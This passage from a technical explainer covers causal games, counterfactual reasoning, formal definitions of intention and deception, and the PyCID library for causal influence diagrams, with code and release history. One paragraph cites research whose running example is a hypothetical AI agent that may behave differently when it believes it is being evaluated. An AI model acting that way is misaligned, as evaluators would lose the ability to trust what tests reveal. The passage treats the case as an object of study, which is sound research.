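If the rival is more likely to choose 0, the agent should choose 1 both times, but then the rival should switch to 1. The same happens with the numbers swapped. If the rival is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, the agent's best behavioural policies are to choose 0 both times or 1 both times, because randomising separately would sometimes make its two choices differ. The rival can exploit either policy, so there is no equilibrium.

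A mixed policy solves the problem, because the agent can use a single random draw to choose between two 0s and two 1s. The agent and the rival then each win half the time. An information link from the agent's first decision to its second also works, because a behavioural policy can then randomise at the first decision and copy the result at the second.

Some equilibria may depend on implausible plans. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two warehouse robots. The first fulfils orders and can move slowly, or quickly at the risk of breaking something. The second sees the first one's speed and decides whether to patrol for broken items. The second robot gets a utility of 5 if it patrols. If it doesn't, it gets 6 when the first robot moves slowly and an expected 4 when the first moves quickly, because something then breaks a third of the time.

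The second robot might adopt a policy of always patrolling. Patrolling can get in the first robot's way, but given this policy, the first robot still does better by moving quickly. Neither robot can then gain by changing its policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first robot did move slowly, the second would do better not to patrol.

Hammond and colleagues exclude such plans by requiring the policies to be an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the diagram that an analyst can solve on its own. They show that a MAID often has more subgames than the corresponding game tree, so the requirement can rule out more implausible plans and the equilibria can be easier to compute.

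This requirement doesn't narrow the answers in the job market, because the firm can't tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one and its decision isn't a separate subgame. A stricter test assumes that every agent occasionally makes a mistake. In the first equilibrium, the firm's best response to graduates depends on who goes to university by mistake. The firm should hire graduates if both types are equally likely to make this mistake, and reject graduates if lazy workers are much more likely to make it. If lazy workers are exactly twice as likely to make it, every hiring probability is optimal. So the stricter test doesn't rule out any of the range from −3/2 to 7/2 either.

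### Random choices as structural functions

In a structural causal game, as in the single-agent version, the choice of exogenous variable limits how an agent can randomise. If the firm has only a fair coin, it can use probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, so it can't hire non-graduates with probability 4/5. The second equilibrium then disappears, even though the rest of the job market is unchanged.

A modeller could fix this with a finer source of randomness, but many different functions would still produce the same probabilities. Suppose a firm hires graduates and non-graduates each with probability 1/2. Here are three ways it could do so:

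- It tosses one coin for each applicant and hires on heads, graduate or not.
- It tosses one coin for each applicant, and hires graduates on heads and non-graduates on tails.
- It has separate coins for graduates and non-graduates.

Suppose the firm has rejected a non-graduate. The probability that it would have hired the same person with a degree is 0 under the first method, 1 under the second, and 1/2 under the third. No assumption about the firm's rationality can settle which is right, because all three methods give it the same expected utility.

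Hammond and colleagues reject letting each agent choose both its function and the distribution of its exogenous variable, because a decision rule would then be a different kind of object from the one in a causal game. This choice would also allow interventions on the source of the randomness, which structural causal models rule out.

They instead give each decision D a separate random draw for every combination of a decision rule π and a decision context pa. The draw E^{π,pa} is one of the options for D, with the probabilities that the rule assigns in that context:

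P(E^{π,pa} = d) = π(d | pa)

The structural function takes the rule in force and the actual context and returns the matching draw. All the draws are independent. In the second equilibrium, for instance, the firm's draw for non-graduates is "hire" with probability 4/5, and its draw for graduates is always "hire".

This collection of draws is infinite because there are infinitely many possible rules, whereas the exogenous variables in the 2021 structural causal influence model have finitely many values. The advantage is that each random decision rule corresponds to exactly one deterministic function, and an analyst can use the same policies and equilibria at all three of Pearl's levels.

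The independence of the draws is an assumption about what a random choice would have been in other circumstances. Hammond and colleagues propose it, which amounts to the third method above, for cases where nothing is known about how the agent randomises. It gives odd results when a rule changes slightly. Suppose a firm hires with probability 0.80 and has just hired someone. If its rule had been 0.81 instead, the construction gives that person only an 81% chance of being hired, because the new rule has its own draw. But if the firm generates a random number between 0 and 1 and hires when it is below the threshold, the correct answer is 100%, because any number below 0.80 is also below 0.81. A modeller who knows that the firm works this way should use the threshold function instead of independent draws.

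### What stays the same in a counterfactual

With the functions in place, an analyst can use Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction, but has to carry them out for each rational outcome that fits the evidence.

Hammond and colleagues ask how a worker who didn't go to university would have fared if they had. The intervention is post-policy, so the firm's rule is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The third equilibrium doesn't apply because in that equilibrium everyone goes to university.

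In the first equilibrium, the evidence reveals nothing about temperament, since no worker goes. The answer is again 5r − 3/2, or anything from −3/2 to 7/2. In the second, only one third of the workers who stay away are hard-working, so the average cost of university for them would be

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3

and the answer is 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. The complete set is therefore the range from −3/2 to 7/2, which includes 10/3. The published answer, again in both versions, is 7/2 alone. That is correct only for the first equilibrium, and only if the firm would always hire graduates.

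A further difficulty arises if the agents would have known about the change. Suppose the worker never goes to university, and the question is how they would have fared if they had always gone and the firm had known. The firm might then have chosen a different rule, so the analyst has to decide which of the actual policies carry over to the imagined world. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles:

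- The simplicity principle carries nothing over. The analyst works out every agent's policy afresh, except where the intervention itself fixes it.
- The closest possible world principle carries over every policy that the intervention couldn't have affected, and recomputes only the rest.

Both give the same answer here. If everyone goes to university, half the graduates are hard-working, the firm hires them, and the worker's expected utility is 7/2.

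The principles can disagree when a game has parts that don't depend on the intervention. Imagine two drivers who share a road, and a trader who sets up a stall on the side where they pass. The game has one equilibrium in which both drivers keep left and another in which both keep right. An analyst knows that they always keep left and asks where the stall would be if its rent were lower. The rent doesn't matter to the drivers, so the stall should surely still be on the left. The closest possible world principle gives this answer. The simplicity principle recomputes the drivers' policies too, so it also allows worlds in which both drivers keep right.

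Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity principle can discard relevant information, but use it in most of the paper because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on causal models with cycles. For the other principle, they provide an algorithm that traces how an intervention spreads through agents who respond to each other.

### Agents that disagree about the game

In a causal game, all the agents have the same correct model of the game. They may observe different things, but they agree on the probabilities before anyone observes anything. Game theorists call this a common prior.

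The equilibria in the job market example depend on this assumption. Suppose the firm wrongly believes that only a quarter of workers are hard-working. If nobody went to university, the firm would reject every applicant, because a quarter is below the threshold of one third. The first equilibrium, in which it hires everyone, would no longer exist. A modeller could predict the firm's behaviour by putting its figure into the diagram, but the diagram would then misstate the share of workers who are hard-working.

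The worker's beliefs about the firm also matter. A worker who thinks the firm has the correct figure may skip university, expecting a utility of 5, but will get 0. To predict what the worker does, an analyst needs to know what the worker believes about the firm's belief, and perhaps further levels of belief.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends MAIDs to games in which agents can have different beliefs about which game they are playing and about each other's beliefs, either to a fixed depth or without limit. The paper proves that the new diagrams are equivalent to game trees with incomplete information and no common prior, so the usual kinds of equilibrium apply to them too.

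But they think these equilibria are often unrealistic. In an equilibrium, each agent's policy must be a good response to the others' actual policies, and it isn't clear how agents with mistaken beliefs about each other would come to expect those policies. Foxabbott and colleagues describe the problem as a violation of common knowledge of rationality. They propose a solution based on recursive best responses, in which an agent works out what policies the others would follow, given what it thinks they believe, and responds to those. The worker above reasons this way, starting from a false belief about the firm.

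Their running example is a hypothetical AI agent undergoing an evaluation. The agent's behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being tested, and the evaluators' conclusions depend on what they think it believes. This approach represents beliefs about other agents' beliefs directly, whereas the staged interventions that Mishra and colleagues introduced can represent some false beliefs about the world.

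### Intention and deception

Researchers can also use structural causal games to define what an agent is trying to do to others. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used them to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and developed the underlying idea of intention for a single agent in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its policy if some alternative policy would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed. In the third equilibrium, if the firm would reject all non-graduates, a lazy worker gets a utility of 3 by going to university and would get 0 by staying away. If the job were guaranteed, staying away would give 5. The worker therefore goes to university intending to get the job.

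Carey's subtractive intent makes the opposite comparison, because it takes the outcome away from the chosen policy instead of guaranteeing it under the alternative.

Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. They count an agent as believing a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false.

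By this standard, the lazy worker deceives the firm. The firm hires the worker, as it would if it could see that they were hard-working, but it would reject them if it could see that they were lazy. The worker knows they are lazy and intends the firm to hire them.

The verdict is debatable because the firm has made no mistake: it knows that half of the graduates are lazy and hires them because the risk is worthwhile. Defining belief by behaviour lets researchers apply the definition to AI systems without first finding out how those systems represent the world, but it doesn't distinguish taking a calculated risk from being convinced. Here, an analyst would want to know the firm's probabilities as well as its decision.

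### Starting from a causal model instead

A causal game starts with decision nodes that have no rules and becomes a causal model when the agents choose them. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) instead starts with a structural causal model, in which the agents' variables already have functions. It uses this to build a concurrent game structure, a standard model in which the agents' actions move a system from one state to the next. Each move corresponds to an intervention on the agents' variables.

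The analyst can then determine the effects of the agents' strategies using Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, which addresses whether one particular event caused another. This approach suits a system whose default behaviour is known, such as machines that follow a fixed program until someone overrides them. In the job market, neither the worker nor the firm has a default, and the analyst draws the diagram to find out what they will do.

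## The definition in software: PyCID

PyCID (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is a Python library for building causal influence diagrams, solving them and finding incentives in them. It adds specific support for decisions and utilities, which earlier Python libraries for Bayesian networks lacked. Most clauses of the definition correspond to a line or two of PyCID code.

Fox and colleagues use the term causal influence model (CIM) for a diagram with its numbers filled in. The graph follows the 2021 definition, in which utility nodes have no children, while the numbers follow the 2019 definition, with a conditional distribution for each chance and utility node and a finite list of options for each decision. A CIM has no exogenous variables.

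### The classes

A class in Python is a template for objects, and a class that inherits from another gets all its functions and can add more. PyCID starts from a class in pgmpy, a library for Bayesian networks, and adds four of its own:

| Class | Inherits from | What it represents or adds |
|---|---|---|
| `BayesianModel` (in pgmpy) | | A Bayesian network |
| `CausalBayesianNetwork` | `BayesianModel` | Interventions and expected values |
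| `MACIDBase` | `CausalBayesianNetwork` | Expected utilities, optimal decision rules and policies |
| `CID` | `MACIDBase` | A diagram with one agent |
| `MACID` | `MACIDBase` | A diagram with several agents, and its Nash equilibria |

The hierarchy roughly follows the theory, in which a causal influence diagram becomes a causal Bayesian network once the agent has a policy. The intervention functions were originally in `MACIDBase`. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, the developers later moved many of that class's functions into a separate class for causal Bayesian networks, which have no agents.

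### The grade prediction program

Fox and colleagues' first example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their application forms. This version of the program has longer names and uses the current syntax:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("Info", "Prediction"),
     ("Info", "Accuracy"),
     ("Prediction", "Accuracy")],
    decisions=["Prediction"],
    utilities=["Accuracy"],
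)

cid.add_cpds(
    Info=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    Prediction=[0, 1],
    Accuracy=lambda Info, Prediction: int(Info == Prediction),
)

solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution["Prediction"])
cid.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={"Prediction": 1})
```

The first argument of `pycid.CID` is the list of arrows, which also names the nodes. The next two arguments list the decision and utility nodes. `Info` is in neither list, so it is a chance node. The arrow from `Info` to `Prediction` is an information link because it enters a decision node, and it needs no special label.

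The function `add_cpds` then adds the numbers to the diagram. An application is weak (0) or strong (1) with equal probability. Accuracy is 1 if the prediction matches the application and 0 otherwise. The prediction has two options but no probabilities. In the Causal Incentives project's *Causal Influence Diagram library*, an early guide to PyCID, a decision's options needed a `DecisionDomain` object, but a plain list is now enough.

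PyCID converts each function into a probability table with an entry for every combination of the parents' values. A node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 such combinations, so tables can become very large in diagrams with many arrows.

The `solve` function returns an optimal decision rule, which here predicts a low grade for a weak application and a high grade for a strong one. The next line adds this rule to the model, using the same function that set the rules for the other nodes. The model now has a rule for every node, so PyCID can compute any probability or the effect of any intervention.

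The last line computes the expected utility when an intervention forces the model to predict a high grade for everyone. The result is 0.5, because half the applications are strong. With no intervention it is 1. The `context` argument is for observations. Passing `{"Prediction": 1}` as the context instead gives 1, because a model that follows the optimal rule predicts a high grade only for strong applications.

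An intervention in the last line is post-policy because the decision rule is already in place. To make a pre-policy intervention, the user changes the rule for a chance node before calling `solve`.

### Incentive checks on the graph

An extended version of the program analyses the fairness example from the 2021 paper. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race influences the school, the school influences the quality of education, and education influences the grade:

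```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [("Race", "School"), ("School", "Education"),
     ("Education", "Grade"), ("Grade", "Accuracy"),
     ("School", "Prediction"), ("Gender", "Prediction"),
     ("Prediction", "Accuracy")],
    decisions=["Prediction"],
    utilities=["Accuracy"],
)

pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "Prediction")
pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "Prediction")

cid.remove_edge("School", "Prediction")

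pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "Prediction")
pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "Prediction")
```

There is no call to `add_cpds`, because these checks need only the graph. The first lists the variables that could be worth observing, and the second lists those that could have a response incentive. The program runs both checks, removes the link from school to prediction, and runs them again. By the graphical criteria, the results are:

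| Check | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | School, education, grade | Race, school, education, grade |
| Response incentive | Race, school | None |

Removing the link, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, eliminates the response incentive on race. But the model's only remaining input is then gender, which doesn't help predict the grade, so it can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of school are equally common, and that students from one get a high grade with probability 0.7 and students from the other with probability 0.3. The best accuracy then falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The graph shows that the school could be useful, but not how much accuracy the university loses by hiding it.

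Fox and colleagues also run the recommendation example, in which a system chooses posts and may influence a user's opinions. PyCID finds possible instrumental control incentives on the influenced opinions, the clicks and the choice of posts. It includes the choice of posts because that is the decision, and every path from a decision to a utility node includes the decision. When the designers reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones, PyCID no longer finds a possible instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions.

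### Functions that compute a number

For two of the four incentive concepts, PyCID can also calculate a value from a complete model:

| Concept | Does the graph permit it? | How large is it in this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | `admits_voi` | `quantitative_voi` |
| Value of control | `admits_voc` | `quantitative_voc` |
| Response incentive | `admits_ri` | No function |
| Instrumental control incentive | `admits_ici` | No function |

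In the first grade prediction program, observing the application raises the best accuracy from 0.5 to 1, so `quantitative_voi` returns 0.5.

Fox and colleagues then change the accuracy node's rule so that the node copies the prediction with probability 0.7, regardless of the application. The best policy is to predict a high grade every time, which earns 0.7 with or without the information. The value of the information is therefore 0, but `admits_voi` still returns "true" because the graph still has an arrow from the application to accuracy. The graph check applies to all models with that graph, while the numerical function applies to only one of them.

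PyCID can also generate random diagrams, with or without random probabilities. The user chooses the number of nodes, decisions and utilities and the density of the arrows, and can require sufficient recall. Fox and colleagues suggest using these diagrams to look for counterexamples to a conjecture or to estimate average properties. A researcher could generate many models with one decision and count how often an observation has a value of 0 even though the graph allows it to be valuable. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues expected such cases to be rare but did not measure how often they occur.

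The incentive checks cover only diagrams with one decision. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed support for several decisions as a likely extension, but the Causal Incentives project's current *PyCID* package page still describes the incentive functions as for single-decision diagrams.

### The user decides whether the arrows are causal

PyCID uses the same `CID` class for causal diagrams and ordinary influence diagrams. Fox and colleagues say that every function except those involving interventions is suitable for an ordinary diagram. But the program cannot enforce this rule, because the user supplies only arrows and lists of nodes, without stating whether the arrows are causal.

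In the calorie example, a user could enter either the original diagram or the reversed one, and `solve` would find the same policy in both. If the user then intervenes on the step count, the results will differ. Each result is correct for the diagram entered, but only the original diagram predicts what happens when someone tampers with a real tracker.

PyCID also doesn't check that the model has the right variables. If the user leaves out a common cause of two nodes, the program calculates the effect of an intervention as if that cause didn't exist.

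### Counterfactuals are missing

Hammond and colleagues place PyCID at the first two levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, association and intervention. Because response incentives and instrumental control incentives are defined by counterfactuals, PyCID has no function to calculate them in a particular model, though it can check for them in a graph.

Fox and colleagues planned to add structural causal models, along with numerical versions of these two incentives. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, requests for the numerical incentives and for a test of whether a model is a structural causal influence model were still open in 2024. As of June 2026, the latest release dated from September 2023, so PyCID still had no built-in way to compute the counterfactuals of a structural causal influence model.

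A user can work around this in a small model by drawing the exogenous variables and the imagined outcomes as extra nodes. Take the three-variable recommendation example, in which people click if their opinion matches the posts, and suppose the system shows apolitical posts. The user of PyCID would add:

- a chance node for whether the person follows the posts or goes against them;
- a second opinion node for the opinion that political posts would have produced, which depends on the same chance node;
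- a second click node, which depends on the actual posts and the second opinion.

The expected value of the second click node is 0.2, which is the expected value of the nested counterfactual that the definition of an instrumental control incentive requires. The user still has to choose the structural functions and work out which nodes to copy. To show that an incentive exists, the user also has to repeat the comparison for every optimal policy.

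### Solving games

A program for several agents differs mainly in having to assign each decision and utility to an agent when listing them. PyCID can then draw the relevance graph, find equilibria and identify subgames, which are parts of the game that an analyst can solve separately.

Fox and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis that choose between waiting at an expensive hotel and waiting at a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. The payoffs are:

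| First taxi | Second taxi | Payoff to first | Payoff to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | 2 | 2 |
| Expensive | Cheap | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap | Expensive | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 1 | 1 |

PyCID finds three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi chooses at random. In one of them, the second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, so the first does better at the cheap one. But if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 by going to the cheap one and only 2 by joining the first. When PyCID searches only for solutions that are equilibria in every subgame, it finds one, in which the first taxi stops at the expensive hotel and the second always chooses the hotel that the first did not.

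Subgames can also save computing time, as Hammond and colleagues show in an experiment with one to nine agents. Each agent places a coin heads or tails up, without seeing the others' choices. The first agent gets a utility of 1 if every coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The remaining agents form pairs, in which one agent wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

Within a pair, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random with equal probability. Each pair is a subgame in the diagram because no one outside the pair affects its payoffs. PyCID can therefore solve the pairs separately and then find the first agent's best choice, which is heads. With nine agents, the first agent's expected payoff is 1/256 for heads and 0 for tails.

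A game tree of the same problem has no smaller subgames, because no agent sees another agent's choice. A solver that uses the tree has to solve for all the agents together, and with nine agents the tree has 2⁹ = 512 end points.

Hammond and colleagues timed both methods with PyCID and Gambit, an established program for solving games, and averaged the times over seven runs. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium took about a thousand times longer in the game tree than in the diagram. The game suits the diagram unusually well because it consists almost entirely of independent pairs. Hammond and colleagues say the two methods take similar amounts of time when neither representation has proper subgames.

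### Releases and maintenance

Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open source projects, dates the first tagged version of PyCID to March 2021. The main releases since then are:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.6 | March 2021 | The version that Fox and colleagues describe |
| 0.2.8 | July 2021 | Requires version 0.1.13 of pgmpy, because later ones caused errors |
| 0.7.0 | December 2021 | Names in a node's function must match its parents' names exactly |
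| 0.8.0 | September 2022 | Finds equilibria with random choices for any number of agents |
| 0.8.1 | October 2022 | Converts diagrams to game trees faster |
| 0.8.2 | September 2023 | Minor corrections to the code |

Because of version 0.7.0, programs copied from the papers need editing. Fox and colleagues name a node `A` but write its value as `a` inside a function, and the current version requires `A` in both places. Hammond and colleagues' programs have the same problem. They also use `MAID` as the name of the class for games, which is `MACID` on the package page.

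Before version 0.8, PyCID could find equilibria with random choices only in games with two agents, using a library called Nashpy. It now uses pygambit, a Python version of Gambit, and has no limit on the number of agents. The developers also replaced three functions that found only equilibria without random choices. The new functions, `get_ne`, `get_ne_in_sg` and `get_spe`, let the user choose a solver, and the solver `"enumpure"` gives the old behaviour.

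Version 0.8.2 was still the latest release in June 2026, according to GitPedia's *Pycid*, a summary generated from the project's GitHub data. This version requires Python 3.8 or later. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, lists PyCID as alpha software, an early version that may be incomplete. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms gave the project a maintenance score of 0 because it had found no code changes and no activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days. It counted three new problem reports and no proposed code changes over the past year. Ecosyste.ms' *pycid* lists 41 downloads in a month.

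The unresolved reports in 2024 included a failed installation and a game with perfect recall for which PyCID could not compute a Nash equilibrium. Such a game always has an equilibrium in behavioural policies, so this failure would be a limitation of the software, not the theory. Researchers using PyCID now may need to install older versions of the libraries it depends on, and should check important results by hand on a small example.

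### Other software

The closest alternative is pyAgrum, a Python library with a core written in C++. Its *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* describes a single class for both ordinary and limited memory influence diagrams. The user's choice of solver determines whether the agent remembers its earlier observations and choices or knows only what the information links specify.

pyAgrum also has functions for interventions and counterfactuals, but they work on a separate class for causal models. For an intervention, the program tries several methods of calculating the effect, including ones for models with hidden variables. To use these functions on a decision problem, a user would first have to solve the influence diagram and then build a causal model with the resulting policy in it. PyCID needs no such step, but pyAgrum can answer counterfactual questions that PyCID can't.

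Fox and colleagues considered pyAgrum and a similar library, PySMILE, before writing their own. In 2021 they found both hard to install and maintain because the libraries mix programming languages, and neither covered causal diagrams or diagrams with several agents. No newer package appears to cover both causal influence diagrams and causal games. The Causal Incentives Working Group also provides a package for drawing diagrams, without calculating anything, in LaTeX, the typesetting system many researchers use for papers.
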